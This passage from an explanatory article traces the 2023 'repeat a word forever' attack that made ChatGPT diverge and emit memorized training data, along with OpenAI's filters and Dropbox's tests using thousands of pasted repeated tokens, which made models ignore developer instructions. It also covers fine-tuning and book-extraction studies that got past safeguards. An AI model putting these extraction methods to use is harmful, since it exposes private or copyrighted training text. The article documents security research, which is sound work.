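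Nasr and colleagues guessed that ChatGPT had memorized unusually large amounts of text because OpenAI had trained it on the same data many times. A company with millions of users has a reason to train a small model for longer, since small models cost less to run. Good web text is limited, so longer training may mean more passes over the same pages. When the team tested open models trained with different numbers of passes, more passes led to more extractable text. OpenAI has not said how many passes it used for ChatGPT.

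If the guess is right, repetition caused the drift and heavy memorization caused the copying. That would help explain why other models could drift similarly but copy very little. It doesn't fully explain ChatGPT's results, because the divergence attack on ChatGPT produced about three times as much memorized text as ordinary prompts to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which had probably memorized much the same material. Perhaps a model copies more when it begins a new document than when it continues a random snippet. OpenAI could test this by giving the base model only a start marker and measuring how much of its output is memorized.

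## How OpenAI responded and what later tests found

OpenAI is not known to have responded to the Reddit posts of May 2023, though Chris Smith guessed in BGR that the company might already have fixed the glitch. The first documented step toward a fix came on 30 August 2023, when Nasr's team sent OpenAI a draft of its paper. The team then waited 90 days, a standard period in computer security for letting a company fix a flaw before it is made public, and published the paper on 28 November.

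By then the prompt no longer worked for at least one reporter. 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*, published the same week, describes an attempt that ended with the summary "Repeating 'poem' request denied". The reporter found some of the study's published passages on the open web, which independently confirms a small part of the study. OpenAI did not immediately reply to the reporter's questions.

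### Refusals and the terms of service

In early December, 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’* reported that ChatGPT now flagged such requests as a violation of its terms of service and content policy. When Neowin tested such a request for *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation*, the warning was only that it "may violate our content policy or terms of service". Neowin tried again and got no training data.

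Business Insider got ordinary refusals when it asked ChatGPT to repeat the words "computer" and "data" forever, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Now Refuses To Repeat A Word Forever, Here's Why*. ChatGPT replied that it was technically unable to perform unending tasks, that the result would be useless, and that users might find it spammy. None of these reasons mentions training data, and a chatbot's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence of its developer's motives.

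A refusal in the chatbot's own words may come from further training or from hidden instructions, while a fixed warning more likely comes from separate software that checks the conversation. OpenAI did not say which of these it had changed.

It is also unclear which rule the requests broke. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2023), the version in force at the time, does not mention repeating words. The closest rule is section 2(c)(iv), which prohibits "any automated or programmatic method to extract data or output" from OpenAI's services, "except as permitted through the API". Typing one request into ChatGPT is not an automated method. Nasr's team did automate its requests, but it sent them through the API.

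Other, broader parts of the terms prohibit attempts to discover the "underlying components" of OpenAI's models and let the company suspend an account that poses a security risk. A lawyer might argue that training data is an underlying component, but there is no sign that OpenAI relied on that argument. The terms that took effect on 31 January 2024 appear to drop the exception for the API. *OpenAI defends itself* (2024), a post on AI and copyright from the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, looked briefly at both versions and found no express rule against making a model reproduce its training data.

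OpenAI declined to tell Neowin whether repeating words was against its policies. CPO Magazine's *Security Researchers* noted that the company had made no public statement about the study, leaving it unclear how complete the fix was. 404 Media's later article *Not Just David Mayer* still listed the ban on "forever" among ChatGPT's unexplained errors.

OpenAI (2024) came closest to a public explanation on 8 January, in a statement about a copyright lawsuit from The New York Times. It called regurgitation, its term for reproducing training text, a "rare bug" that is more common when content appears many times in the training data. It said that deliberately manipulating a model to regurgitate was against its terms, but did not name a clause or mention repeated words. It also reported "much progress" in making recent models resist such attacks, but gave no figures.

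ChatGPT copied little when Nasr's team prompted it with random snippets, so "rare" is a fair description of ordinary use. But that low rate is weak evidence of how much text the model could reproduce under attack.

### Dropbox's test of the filter

The most detailed outside test of OpenAI's fix came from Dropbox, which used OpenAI's models in its own products. Breitenbach and Wood say the company found in April 2023 that repeated characters in the user's part of a prompt could make a model ignore the developer's instructions. Further tests in October indicated that repeated tokens caused the problem, and that repeated characters had worked only because they produced repeated tokens.

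In one of these tests, on 26 October, Dropbox put 16,000 copies of a one-token word between two questions. GPT-3.5 ignored the first question, then repeated a one-sentence answer to the second until it reached its length limit. In another, 3,500 copies of a different word led to an explicit passage about dog health. Dropbox called the passage a hallucination and did not report searching for a source.

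These tests help to date OpenAI's first filter, which rejected prompts containing many copies of a single token. Breitenbach and Wood say at one point that OpenAI added it after Nasr's paper came out, and at another that filtering had begun by publication. The API still accepted such prompts on 26 October, 57 days after Nasr's team contacted OpenAI, and the first refusal that Dropbox shows is from 4 January 2024, so the API filter probably arrived between those dates. 404 Media's failed attempt in November shows that ChatGPT had some defense by then, but it may have been a separate one.

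In January 2024 Dropbox found that the filter missed some longer patterns. Certain two-token strings, repeated thousands of times, still reached the models and made their output drift off topic. GPT-3.5 responded to one with text from the online manual of a programming tool. Dropbox's Breitenbach and Wood counted stretches of 11, 43, 21 and 37 tokens that matched the manual, and argued that the model was extremely unlikely to match over 100 tokens in a row by chance.

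The four matching stretches total 112 tokens, but non-matching words separate some of them, and the longest is only 43 tokens. By this count, the passage would narrowly fail the 50-token rule that Nasr's team used. Dropbox's conclusion is still probably right, because four sentences that closely follow the same page are unlikely to be a coincidence. The repeated string hinted at the tool, so it may explain the passage's subject, but it doesn't explain the exact wording.

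GPT-4 produced a passage from the Book of Genesis that was very close, but not identical, to a 2016 edition of the English Standard Version. The passage did not appear every time, and a longer run added verses from 2 Samuel and Esther. GPT-4 had surely memorized parts of the Bible because so many websites quote it, and the passage exposed nothing private. But Nasr's team had reported that its own attack failed on GPT-4, so Dropbox's test is better evidence that this model could also produce memorized text. Some of the strange text jazzsequence got from GPT-4 may therefore have been copied.

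Dropbox reported its findings to OpenAI on 24 January. According to Breitenbach and Wood, OpenAI soon confirmed that both were training data extraction vulnerabilities. The confirmation matters because only OpenAI can search the training data, though Breitenbach and Wood do not say whether it did. By 29 January the API was also rejecting the longer patterns. Dropbox published its account on 19 March with OpenAI's permission, about five weeks before the end of the 90-day period OpenAI had requested.

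### Why longer repeats worked for Dropbox

Dropbox's results seem to contradict Nasr's finding that ChatGPT never diverged on words made up of several tokens, but the two teams used different methods. Nasr's team asked the model to do most of the repeating. Dropbox pasted the repeats into the prompt, using 2,048 copies for GPT-3.5 and 12,000 for GPT-4. It also tested later versions of the models.

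Dropbox was also looking for strings that worked. It found one by chance and wrote a script to search for others, but Breitenbach and Wood do not report how many strings failed. Their examples show that some two-token strings can cause drift, but not how common such strings are.

One of Dropbox's tests is consistent with Nasr's finding. When Dropbox asked GPT-4 to repeat a two-token phrase forever, the model wrote more than 10,700 tokens in under ten minutes, apparently without drifting from the phrase. Dropbox reported this as a possible way to overload OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI responded with a time limit but did not confirm that the behavior was a bug. The test also casts doubt on ChatGPT's explanation to Business Insider, because no technical limit stopped GPT-4 from repeating the phrase thousands of times.

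*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), the doctoral thesis of Nasr's co-author A. Feder Cooper, describes the team's result more cautiously. According to the thesis, repeating a single token almost always led to divergence, while sequences of two or three tokens were "more variable". This is consistent with Dropbox's examples, as is Yona and colleagues' finding that mixed tokens can create false attention sinks in open models.

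### Patching an exploit and fixing a vulnerability

When Nasr's team published its study, it warned that OpenAI could block the exploit, the particular prompt used in the attack, without fixing the vulnerability, the flaw that made the attack possible. The researchers gave the example of a program that builds database commands out of whatever a visitor types. An attacker could type "drop table", a command that deletes data. A firewall could block any message containing those words, but the program would still treat visitors' text as commands, and an attacker could find another harmful one.

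The exploit was asking ChatGPT to repeat a word. Nasr and colleagues identified two vulnerabilities behind it: language models can diverge, and they memorize training data. A filter for repeated words does not fix either vulnerability. In the conference version of their study, they write that the original attack no longer works but that the general problem of divergence remains.

Dropbox's two-token strings support the distinction only weakly, because they were a close variation on the original prompt and OpenAI blocked them within days by widening the filter. A stronger test is whether the models would still reproduce memorized text without any repetition.

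Nasr's team ran such a test using fine-tuning, a service that lets OpenAI's customers train a finished model further on their own examples. The researchers fine-tuned models on either ordinary documents from The Pile or passages that the divergence attack had extracted. They collected 1,000 replies from each model and looked for 50-token matches with the reference corpus, excluding anything in the fine-tuning examples.

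| Model | Replies with copied text before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on ordinary documents | After fine-tuning on extracted passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.29% | 10.23% | 23.73% |
| GPT-4 | 0.97% | 11.49% | 20.46% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 3.71% |

Fine-tuning cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4. Training on text from the earlier attack produced the highest rates of copying, but even after training on ordinary documents, about one in ten replies from either model contained copied text. In the most successful GPT-3.5 test, copied passages made up 16.9% of all tokens, almost six times the share from the divergence attack.

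The fine-tuning result supports the divergence attack's result using a different method, but it doesn't show that ordinary ChatGPT users would see memorized text. Cooper (2026) points out in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that fine-tuning changes the model, so the researchers were no longer testing the one the public used. OpenAI's filter may have protected the public product quite well while the memorized text remained in the model.

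### Copying whole books

Later studies looked for memorized books, which are much longer than the passages ChatGPT produced in 2023. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, over twice the minimum in Nasr's rule.

For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the researchers recovered 95.8% of the book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok produced the text without any attempt to get around their safeguards, but Claude and GPT-4.1 did not. These figures come from single runs with different settings, so they are not a fair ranking of the models. Most tests on other books recovered 10% or less.

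As a check, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended. None of the models could continue even its opening, which makes it much less likely that the method was producing false matches.

The 4.0% figure for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still amounts to about 3,200 words. One passage was 821 words long, probably longer than anything Nasr's team got from ChatGPT with the divergence attack, though the newer study allowed small differences in wording. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but Ahmed and colleagues note that such a refusal does not show that the model hasn't memorized the rest of the book. The low figure is therefore better evidence of working safeguards than of limited memorization.

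The researchers told the four companies about their results on 9 September 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind acknowledged the message. When the 90 days ended in December, the method still worked on some of the systems.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (March 2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues reported even more copying from models they had fine-tuned, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never copied more than 26 words in a row from the 81 books they tested. Afterwards, the longest copied passages in the study were over 460 words, and the researchers say the fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books.

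Cooper, who also worked on Nasr's study and the earlier book study, argues that the 85–90% figure is invalid. It includes matches as short as five words, pooled from 100 replies to each prompt, and many such phrases could occur by chance. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the text, which may have revealed some of its wording. Liu's team removed phrases that appeared in both the prompt and the reply and checked for chance matches, but Cooper considers these precautions inadequate.

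Liu and colleagues' breakdown supports much of this criticism. When they fine-tuned a model on one author and tested it on others, about 77% of the words they counted came from matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% came from matches of at least 50. Since the average coverage was 48.5%, the long matches covered roughly 3% of a typical book. But they covered much more of some books, including 68.9% of *Coraline* in GPT-4o's output, and Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine copies.

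These results are hard to reconcile with the simplest reading of OpenAI's 2023 statement to the US Copyright Office, quoted by Liu and colleagues, that "the models do not store copies of the information that they learn from". A model must hold enough information to rebuild the passages it reproduces, even though it consists of numbers and nobody could open it and read a page of *Coraline*. Whether that information counts as a copy is partly a legal question.

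### Repeated tokens in later models

The book studies show that memorization persists, but the models they tested did not diverge as ChatGPT did in 2023. Google's tests for *Gemini 2.5* were closer to the original glitch. Google sent its models 3,750 prompts based on 125 single-token characters, much as Reddit users had tried one letter after another. The Gemini 2.5 models diverged about 59% of the time and the smaller Gemini 2.0 models about 69%, compared with 44% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

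Drift therefore became more common, but copying stayed rare. Google found no personal information in the memorized text from these newer models. For Gemini, at least, reducing copying did not require stopping the drift. Less copying protects privacy better than a filter alone could, because a user who gets past the filter has less to extract.

There is much less public evidence about newer OpenAI models. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* that Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted from the repetition while OpenAI's GPT-5-mini kept repeating, but they did not check any of the text for training data. No known public test from 2026 uses repeated tokens on a current OpenAI model and checks the output for copied text, and OpenAI has made no known newer statement about the 2023 attack.
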